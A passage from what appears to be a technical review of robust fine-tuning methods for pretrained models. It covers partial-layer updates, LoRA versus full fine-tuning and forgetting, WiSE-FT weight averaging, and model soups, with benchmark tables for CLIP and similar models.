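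Some gains were larger with CLIP ViT-B/16. With 100 labelled images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, training only the layer that embeds the image gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. With 62 satellite images from Africa, training only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for training all layers.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the location of the change matters by adding noise to one block of a CIFAR-10 network and then retraining different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining all layers and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer.

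A two-layer network shows why the best layer to update depends on the shift. If the shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, replacing the first layer B with BA⁻¹ undoes it. Changing only the head may not be enough, because a ReLU can set all the features of the shifted inputs to zero. If the shift instead multiplies every label by t, multiplying the head by t is enough.

Training more layers than necessary can also cause feature distortion. Suppose a linear network has one feature, with head v = 1, feature weights b = (1, 1, 0) and true weights (1, 1, 1). The source data covered the first two directions, and the new examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both with label 1. If v is frozen, b₃ grows to 1 and the model predicts every input correctly. If v is trainable, training keeps v² − b₁² − b₃² at 0, so v grows to about 1.19. Since neither new example uses the second direction,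 b₂ stays at 1, and the prediction for (0, 1, 0) rises from 1 to about 1.19. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that first-layer training can reach zero error where full fine-tuning never does.

Their automatic version, Auto-RGN, needs only one run. It gives each layer a learning rate based on the size of its gradient relative to its weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached only 87.7%, six points below tuning only the best block.

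### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows many layers to change, but each only in a few directions. It replaces a pretrained m × n weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where W₀ stays frozen, B is m × r, A is r × n and α sets the scale. (This B is not the feature extractor's B.) The rank r is much smaller than m and n. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

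Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained the language model Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science, so their results concern the model's other abilities rather than its performance on the same task under distribution shift.

After training on coding instructions, the fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7% of a set of programming problems. LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning lowered the average on the other tests to 41.4%, while LoRA at rank 64 kept it at 50.9%. At low ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. At rank 256, it learned as much about coding and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

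Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also found less forgetting with LoRA when both methods were equally accurate on the new task. With high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. They traced this to intruder dimensions, strong directions in the new weight matrices that resemble none of the main directions in the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, so LoRA's low-rank form itself causes some of the forgetting. In one mathematics model, shrinking the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%.

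Most of LoRA's apparent advantage may come from the learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) note that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the best learning rate for the new task. When Liu and colleagues varied the rate and included intermediate checkpoints, full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much. The same pattern held for Llama-2-7B on mathematics, but Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning better there. The question remains open for code at that scale.

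Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate would be unfair. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA's best rate is about 0.001 for models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA was two points less accurate than full fine-tuning at preset rates. But tuning the rate raised LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the preset rates could account for the whole gap.

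Results also conflict when a model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, as each new task added more intruder dimensions. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT language model forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

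LoRA may still be a sensible default among methods that train few weights. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But LoRA does not prevent forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) recovered about four points of the lost accuracy by adding a weighted penalty to LoRA.

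### The cost in ID accuracy

Keeping the pretraining loss and updating only some layers both limit how much the features and the layers that use them can change together to fit the training data. FLYP ties the head to the text encoder, Lipsum-FT ties the features to the text encoder, and partial updates leave some of the original layers or directions unchanged.

The text-based methods usually don't reduce ID accuracy on ImageNet, but some do on specialized images that CLIP handles poorly. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, CAR-FT scores 45.8 on iWildCam's ID test set, compared with 47.2 for FT. CaRot, which adds a penalty to FLYP's loss when the model departs from its running average, gets 51.9% on FMoW's ID test set, where FT gets 68.6%. FLYP without the penalty also gets 68.6%, so the contrastive loss alone doesn't explain the drop.

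Partial updates lose accuracy when the task requires changes to the frozen part. On the African satellite images, training only the embedding layer gave 36.0%, three points less than training everything. LoRA falls furthest behind full fine-tuning when there is much to learn. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, LoRA solved only 22.4% of the programming problems even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank that LoRA typically allows.

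## Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Probing first, penalties and partial updates all change how fine-tuning proceeds. WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, leaves training alone and combines the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one afterwards. The procedure of Wortsman and colleagues has three steps:

1. Build a head from the class names, as for zero-shot classification. Its weights and those of the pretrained image encoder together form θ₀.
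2. Fine-tune from θ₀ with the usual cross-entropy loss. Call the resulting weights θ₁.
3. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 and set every weight to (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The averaged model is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run, and trying another α requires no further training. Fine-tuning has to start from the zero-shot head, because a randomly initialized head would have no useful counterpart in θ₀. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when one knows nothing about the shift.

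### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the head, from V₀ to V₁, with one column per class. Both models then have the same features g(x), and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)V₀ + αV₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀV₀ + αg(x)ᵀV₁.

Averaging the weights therefore gives the same result as running both models and averaging their outputs, an old technique called ensembling.

When fine-tuning changes several layers, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the outputs, because the layers multiply. In the network f(x) = vbx, let fine-tuning change v by Δv and b by Δb. The output of the averaged weights differs from the average of the two outputs by −α(1 − α)ΔvΔb·x. This difference is negligible if both changes are small, but large changes can make the averaged network much worse than either original. For example, v = b = 1 and v = b = −1 both compute f(x) = x, but their average,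 v = b = 0, outputs zero for every input. Averaging the weights of two deep networks trained from different random weights likewise gives a network that performs no better than chance.

Wortsman and colleagues prove that averaging weights and averaging outputs give the same result if the output is a linear function of the weights along the line from θ₀ to θ₁. Fine-tuned CLIP models seem fairly close to this case. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, compared the two methods for a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16. Averaging weights gave 82.5% on ImageNet and 60.6% over five shifts, while averaging predicted probabilities gave 82.2% and 60.2%. Averaging outputs takes twice the computation because both networks must process every image.

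### Results for CLIP

The table gives the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned on ImageNet, for five values of α.

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | A | ObjectNet | Sketch | R | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 70.5 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 90.3 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.5 |
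| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 86.1 | 78.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 76.8 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beats both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on all six test sets. Most of the ImageNet gain comes in the first quarter of the path from θ₀ to θ₁, where accuracy under distribution shift also rises. Most of the damage from fine-tuning comes in the last quarter, where accuracy falls by ten points on ImageNet-A and slightly on ImageNet.

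Averaging can also improve robustness when fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head, averaging at α = 0.5 raised accuracy under shift from 72.6% to 75.9%, above the zero-shot model's 73.4%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points.

The linear theory of feature distortion also can't explain the whole gain. In that theory, an input u outside the training span keeps its pretrained features B₀u, so its prediction vᵀB₀u depends only on the head v. The averaged model's prediction for u is then the weighted average of the two original predictions, which can beat both only where one is too high and the other too low. Averaging can therefore recover accuracy lost to distortion, but it can outperform the zero-shot model only if the two models make different errors.

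### Other shifts and other models

WiSE-FT also works on shifts where the zero-shot model performs much worse than the fine-tuned one. The iWildCam scores below are F1, and the OOD score for FMoW is accuracy in the worst region. CIFAR-10.2 is another reproduction of CIFAR-10. The last two rows are test sets of video frames, for which Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head.

| Test data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
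|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ID | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, OOD | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, ID | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, OOD | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

On iWildCam, averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the pretrained model, which scores only 15.5, added six points at new cameras. On the video frames, where fine-tuning had lowered scores the most, averaging recovered most of the loss, but the averaged model still scored below the zero-shot model.

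Averaging can improve accuracy even without distribution shift. On seven ordinary classification datasets, the averaged model was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned one, although fine-tuning optimizes directly for accuracy on such data. On CIFAR-10, averaging cut the error from 1.4% to 0.7%.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with other pretrained models. ALIGN and BASIC are image-and-text models similar to CLIP. The JFT model is a large vision transformer trained to classify images from the JFT dataset. It has no text encoder, so they matched its classes by hand to 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

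| Model | ImageNet: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Shifts: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

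Averaging raised accuracy under shift for all five models, including ALIGN and the JFT model, whose accuracy under shift had not fallen during fine-tuning. At α = 0.5, however, ALIGN lost 1.9 points on ImageNet and the JFT model lost 2.5. At α = 0.8, each lost only 0.2 points and still gained about two under shift. BASIC-L instead did best with a lower α, between 0.1 and 0.2. At α = 0.5, it was less accurate under shift than its zero-shot version.

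### Learning rates and running averages

Before averaging, the robustness of a fine-tuned model depends heavily on settings that hardly affect its ID accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but the lower rate was up to 8 points more accurate under shift. Choosing the rate by ImageNet accuracy can even favor the less robust model. Raising the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased ImageNet accuracy by five points but reduced accuracy under shift by eight.

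WiSE-FT makes the choice of learning rate much less important. Even for a model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00003, averaging its weights with the pretrained weights did at least as well as fine-tuning alone at any learning rate tested.

Running averages of the weights during training did about as well, and for one version the reason is simple algebra. Let the running average start at μ₀ = θ₀, and after each training step t set μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ, with β just below 1. After T steps,

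μ_T = β^T θ₀ + (1 − β^T) μ̂,

where μ̂ is a weighted average of the weights visited during training. The running average is therefore WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, applied to μ̂ instead of θ₁. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, the pretrained weights still make up 37% of the result.

### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging relies on linear mode connectivity, the property that accuracy stays high along the straight line between two sets of weights. Frankle and colleagues observed it between networks that had shared the first part of their training, and Neyshabur and colleagues observed it between two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. WiSE-FT, by Wortsman and colleagues, extends the idea to the line between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

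The usual definition assumes that both ends are about equally accurate, which is not so for a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compare the averaged model with a simple alternative, which is to pick one of the two models at random for each image, the fine-tuned one with probability α. This gives an accuracy of

(1 − α)Acc(θ₀) + αAcc(θ₁).

On ImageNet and all five of its shifts, the averaged weights did at least as well as picking randomly between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, for every α. At α = 0.5, averaging gave the large CLIP model 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, while random picking would give 81.4% and 71.0%.

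Connectivity explains why averaging does not ruin the network's accuracy, but not why an averaged model should outperform both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, or why the gain should be larger under distribution shift. Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured that averages lie nearer the centre of a low-error basin, but their two models had trained on the same data. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how the error landscapes for ordinary and shifted images are related.

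### Complementary errors

A more direct explanation is that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models fail on different images. Wortsman and colleagues counted the images on which the two models disagree and one is right. They found more such images than for two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet, so combining the zero-shot and fine-tuned models could correct more errors.

The average must also favour the right model when the two disagree. Outputs with a clear winner count for more in an average than outputs that are nearly tied. The margin between a model's highest and second-highest class scores measures this difference. The fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had the larger margin under shift. Accordingly, when the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shift except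 ImageNet-V2. This happens without any need to detect the shift. These measurements are for models with only the head trained, where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs.

Experiments with unrelated networks support this explanation. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and EfficientNet-B6, a separately trained convolutional network. EfficientNet-B6 alone got 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. The equal average got 86.2% and 75.9%, almost as good as WiSE-FT and better under shift than either network alone. The two networks have different architectures, so their weights can't be interpolated. Most of WiSE-FT's robustness may therefore come from combining different predictions, and linear mode connectivity may be needed only to combine them within a single network.

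### Diverse spurious features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT correctly classifies a substantial number of images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models get wrong, so averaging does more than choose between their predictions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the number of these images exceeds the averaged model's net gain over the better of the two originals, so averaging must also misclassify some images that one of the originals got right.

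They explain this with the example of a dog that has brown fur and stands on grass. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and scores dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0. The other uses shape and fur, and scores dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6. Both predictions are wrong, but averaging the scores gives dog 0.4, cow 0.3 and camel 0.3, so the combined prediction is correct. This works because the reliable feature, shape, supports "dog" in both models, while their spurious features support different wrong answers.

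Their theory makes this precise for three classes. Each model adds up votes from two reliable features and three spurious ones, and the two models share no features. In the training data, every feature votes for the correct class. Under shift, each spurious feature keeps its vote with probability 1 − p and otherwise votes for one of the three classes at random. Ignoring ties, a single model is wrong when all three of its spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³, or 5.4% at p = 0.9. The combined model has four reliable features and six spurious ones, so a wrong class wins only if it gets at least five votes and no spurious feature votes for the correct class. This has probability 14(p/3)⁶, or 1.0% at p = 0.9.

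This reverses the usual advice to remove spurious features. If a model can't avoid them, many weak ones are better than a few strong ones. The theory also predicts that averaging a good model with one that has learned no reliable features can give a worse result than using the good model alone.

The proof assumes unlimited data, little noise, orthogonal features, and two models fitted to the ID data. CLIP's zero-shot model has not been fitted to ImageNet, so its spurious features come from web data and may differ more from the fine-tuned model's than the theory requires. The experiment also differed considerably from WiSE-FT. Lin and colleagues trained two networks from different random weights on images with 32 coloured patches, each a spurious feature, and averaged their outputs. Averaging raised accuracy from about 71% to 78.6% at p = 0.7, and from about 26% to 29.3% at p = 0.9. It helped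 little when there was only one spurious feature, which both networks learned.

The same analysis suggests why averaging weights sometimes works better than averaging outputs. Suppose each network has a feature layer and a head. In each layer of the weight-averaged network, a feature that both models use has twice the weight of a feature that only one uses, so its influence is four times as large. Averaging outputs makes its influence only twice as large. The greater emphasis on shared features helps if most of them are reliable.

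Lin and colleagues also point to a weakness of WiSE-FT, which is that a model much more confident than the other dominates the average. They found that a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 was badly overconfident under shift, with average confidence above 70% on ImageNet-A but accuracy of only 37%. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that the zero-shot model is the more confident one under shift, because that finding was about margins between raw scores in models with only the head trained.

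Their remedy, BANG, fine-tunes with label smoothing and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both make the model less confident. Averaging with the pretrained weights then gave 64.9% accuracy under shift, compared with 63.0% for WiSE-FT, and about the same accuracy on ImageNet. The fine-tuned model was already almost three points more robust before averaging, which could explain the gain. However, dividing the ordinary fine-tuned weights by a constant before averaging, which also lowers confidence, worked nearly as well as BANG, so confidence does seem to matter.

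### Why one α does not suit all data

Zhu and colleagues treat a model's predicted probability as the true one plus a random error with mean zero. If the errors of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are independent and have variances s₀ and s₁, the error of their average has variance

(1 − α)²s₀ + α²s₁,

which is lowest at α = s₀/(s₀ + s₁). Say that s₀ = 3 and s₁ = 1 on ID data. The best α is then 0.75, and the variance falls to 0.75, below that of the better model. If the shift swaps the two variances, the best α is 0.25.

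In practice, the best α differs for ID and OOD accuracy. For CLIP ViT-B/16, Zhu and colleagues found the best ID accuracy at α = 0.5 and the best OOD accuracy at α = 0.3. Choosing α for one kind of data lost between 1.6 and 3.6 points on the other. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for the same model, the optima are about 0.7 for ID and 0.4 for OOD. Using the ID optimum loses 2.9 points of OOD accuracy, and using the OOD optimum loses 2.1 points of ID accuracy.

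The errors of the pretrained and fine-tuned models are probably not independent, because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the pretrained one. If the errors have equal variance and correlation c, averaging the two models' outputs equally multiplies that variance by (1 + c)/2. This reduces the variance by half at c = 0 but by only a tenth at c = 0.8. The argument is also about averaging outputs, so it applies to averaging weights only to the extent that both methods give similar predictions.

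When WiSE-FT is applied to the large CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under distribution shift both rise up to α = 0.35. Between 0.35 and about 0.7, ImageNet accuracy rises by 1.4 points while average accuracy under shift falls by 2.5. Beyond about 0.7, neither rises. In 2026 Morelli and colleagues described WiSE-FT as effectively trading ID performance against OOD performance, which is true for this model only in the middle range.

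### When averaging fails

A zero-shot model that cannot do the task adds nothing useful to the average. Singh and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP performed close to chance on Camelyon17, which has two classes.

| Camelyon17, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 99.5 | 94.3 |

Averaging lost 24 points at both the old and the new hospitals. At the new hospitals it did worse than picking one of the models at random for each image, which would give 72.9%. On Camelyon17, Singh and colleagues chose among α = 0, 0.5 and 1 by ID accuracy and ended up with α = 1, which is plain fine-tuning. Their conclusion that WiSE-FT with CLIP improved robustness there at every amount of data is therefore not evidence for averaging. On iWildCam, where they used α = 0.5, WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only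 method to improve robustness at every amount of data. A low zero-shot score is not in itself the problem, because it can still be well above chance. Zero-shot CLIP gets only 28% on FMoW, but guessing among its 62 classes would get less than 2%.

Averaging may also add nothing to a model that another method has already made robust. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) covers the main object in each training image with patches from another image. It then penalizes differences between the fine-tuned model's features and the pretrained model's features for the altered image, so that the model doesn't learn to infer the object from its background. With CLIP ViT-B/32, this gave 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 53.1% under distribution shift, compared with 76.6% and 52.4% for WiSE-FT.

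When Xiao and colleagues averaged their fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot ones, accuracy under shift improved only for α close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy fell. They suggest that their fine-tuned weights have left the low-error basin that the pretrained model shares with ordinary fine-tuned models, but they did not test this. It would be a little surprising, since their penalty keeps features near the pretrained ones. Alternatively, their fine-tuned model may already retain most of what the zero-shot model could add, so the two no longer make complementary errors. CLIP's ResNet-50 is a clearer case of lost connectivity, because Tian and colleagues saw its accuracy collapse along the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

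Many pretrained models, including those trained on unlabelled images, have no zero-shot head. Singh and colleagues used a linear probe in place of the zero-shot model and averaged its weights with those of the LP-FT model initialized from it. With the full training sets, averaging raised OOD accuracy over LP-FT alone by 5.2 points on Camelyon17, but lowered it by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 5.7 on iWildCam. The probe's head has already been fitted to the ID data, so the two models may complement each other less than a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model do.

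### Choosing α without shifted data

ID accuracy is a poor basis for choosing α. For BASIC-L, ImageNet accuracy stays between 87.8% and 87.9% from α = 0.35 to α = 0.85, while average accuracy under shift falls from 84.4% to 79.6%. ALIGN does best on ImageNet at α = 0.9 or above, where its accuracy under shift is at least two points below its peak near α = 0.5.

A fixed α = 0.5 avoids this problem and works well for CLIP. It was within 0.5 points of the best average accuracy under shift for both ViT-B/16 and the larger model, but 1.6 points short for BASIC-L. The best α also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head on one example per class, zero-shot CLIP outperformed the fine-tuned model and a small α worked best. Larger values worked better with more data.

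Some developers choose α on the test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding fashion products, tries ten values and keeps the one with the best worst-case lead over two baselines across the evaluation benchmarks. It calls this standard practice and argues that a single number leaves little room for overfitting. The choice still uses knowledge of the shift that a user facing a new one won't have, even though one number can't memorize a test set. The results for BASIC-L suggest that this knowledge can add more than a point.

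### A different α for each layer or input

One way to avoid choosing a single α is to let it vary. Tian and colleagues' learned limits, when applied once after training, amount to a separate α for each layer. Other methods set α for each input, so they can rely more on the fine-tuned model for a photograph and more on the zero-shot model for a sketch.

Zhu and colleagues combine the two models' outputs instead of their weights. They store the features of training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. The closer a new image is to this set, the more weight they give the fine-tuned model's prediction. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the method reached 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% under distribution shift. The second figure is 1.6 points higher than they got by averaging outputs with a fixed α. They conclude that the method removes the tradeoff between ID and OOD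 accuracy. But in Wortsman and colleagues' runs, weight averaging at α = 0.6 reached 82.4% and 61.9% with one network and no stored features. The comparison is rough because the runs are separate, but it gives little sign that the method beats a well-chosen fixed α.

*DaWin* (2024) distinguishes static interpolation, which uses a single coefficient, from dynamic interpolation, in which the coefficient depends on the input or the domain. Its ideal reference sets the coefficient for each image from the ratio of the two models' losses on the true label. Labels aren't available at test time, so a usable method needs a substitute for these losses.

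For medical images, *T3* (2025) runs pretrained CLIP and a fine-tuned expert model on each image and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much their predictions differ. A smooth function converts the divergence into the coefficient for averaging the two models' weights. The divergence is the same whichever model is right, so it can't by itself identify the better one. T3 also sets thresholds on the entropy of each model's prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is.

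Per-input averaging loses much of WiSE-FT's appeal because each image needs a prediction from each original model, a new set of averaged weights and then a third prediction. T3 has a batch version because its developers consider this impractical at scale. *ACE-Merging* (2026), which proposes a data-free merging method, similarly argues that test-time methods in general can do better on particular tasks but slow the model down or require representative test data.

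## Averaging several fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT averages the weights of one fine-tuned model with the pretrained weights it started from. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different learning rates, augmentations and training lengths, then keep the version with the best held-out accuracy and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the weights of these fine-tuned models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

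A uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tuned models. One bad run can ruin it, so Wortsman and colleagues mainly use a greedy soup, which they build as follows:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out ID data, and start the soup with the best one.
2. Average the weights of the next model with those of every model already in the soup.
3. Keep the new model if this average is at least as accurate on the held-out data as the current soup. Otherwise discard it.
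4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every model has had its turn.

Take three invented models, A, B and C, with held-out accuracies of 80.0%, 79.5% and 79.0%. B had a very high learning rate.

| Weights averaged | Held-out accuracy (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | Start with A |
| A and B | 76.0 | Discard B |
| A and C | 80.6 | Keep C |

The greedy soup is the average of A and C, even though C is the weakest model on its own. Its accuracy on the held-out data can't be lower than A's, because the procedure starts with A and adds a model only if that accuracy doesn't drop. Its OOD accuracy could still be lower than A's.

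### Accuracy on ImageNet and its shifts

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with random settings, starting each run from a linear probe. The greedy soup kept five of the models.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
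| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Average of all models' outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Average of greedily chosen models' outputs | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 under distribution shift. The uniform soup gained even more under shift but scored 0.4 points below the best single model on ImageNet. Some of its robustness may come from the individual models rather than from averaging, since it includes every model trained at a low learning rate, and those models are more robust.

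The gains were smaller for ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer pretrained on three billion images. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 models and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the model with the best held-out accuracy. Under distribution shift, the soup reached 85.02% and the single model 84.38%.

Soups also did better than WiSE-FT applied to any single run. Averaging a soup with the pretrained weights improved accuracy under shift further.

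In the CLIP experiment, greedy selection worked better on ImageNet when it averaged outputs and better under shift when it averaged weights. For two models, Wortsman and colleagues approximate the difference in loss as

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½α(1 − α)(−L″ + β²V).

Here α is the mixing coefficient, L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models, and β is a constant that calibrates the soup's confidence. V measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across the classes to which the soup assigns high probability. A bowl-shaped loss (L″ > 0) favours the soup. V always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models give similar outputs or the soup is confident. The approximation fails at high learning rates. Output averaging also makes a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, which soups don't do.

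### Why an average can beat its members

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They averaged all 50 models to estimate the centre around which the runs scatter.

| Models averaged | Distance from the centre | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
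| 3 | 7.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |

The distances are almost exactly what they would be if each run's weights were the centre plus independent random noise. Averaging cancels the noise and keeps what the runs have in common. Under distribution shift, the average of all 50 models was slightly more accurate than zero-shot CLIP (48.5%), whereas single models were two points worse.

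Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse this more formally. Let f̄(x) be the mean prediction for input x over all the runs that a training recipe could produce. For squared loss, the expected OOD error of an average of M models is

bias² + var/M + ((M − 1)/M)·cov + O(Δ²),

where the first three terms are averages over OOD inputs. The bias is y − f̄(x), the error that remains in the mean prediction. The variance is the mean squared deviation of one run's prediction from f̄(x), and the covariance is the mean product of two runs' deviations. Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and the averaged weights. This last term, called locality, appears because averaging weights only approximates averaging outputs.

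A single model has an expected error of bias² + var, and averaging M models reduces this by (1 − 1/M)(var − cov), ignoring the locality term. If bias² = 1, var = 4 and cov = 1, one model has an error of 5 and an average of 20 has an error of 2.15. The error approaches 2 as more models are added. The formula predicts that two models give half of the possible gain and five give four-fifths. In Jang and colleagues' table, two models give a little over half of the gain from 50, and five give almost nine-tenths.

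Each term requires something different of the fine-tuning runs.

| Term | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Bias | Better pretraining or training data, but not more runs |
| Variance | More runs |
| Covariance | Runs that make different mistakes, for example because their learning rates, augmentation or data order differ |
| Locality | The same pretrained weights and starting head for every run, and moderate settings |

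The last two requirements conflict, because runs that differ more also tend to end further apart. Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, therefore varies the settings only mildly. In their experiments, extreme settings or different starting heads could make the averaged model worse than the individual models.

The DiWA paper tests the method on DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets that each contain several domains, such as clip art and photographs. Each domain in turn serves as the OOD test set, and the others are used for training. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

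| Method | Random head (%) | Probed head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Average of weights along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Average of 20 runs' outputs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Average of 20 runs' weights (DiWA) | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Average of 60 runs' weights (DiWA) | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging checkpoints from a single run provides most of the benefit. Averaging twenty separate runs adds only 0.2 points with a random head and 0.5 with a probed one. Probing first therefore helps averaging as well as individual models, perhaps because it keeps the runs closer together.

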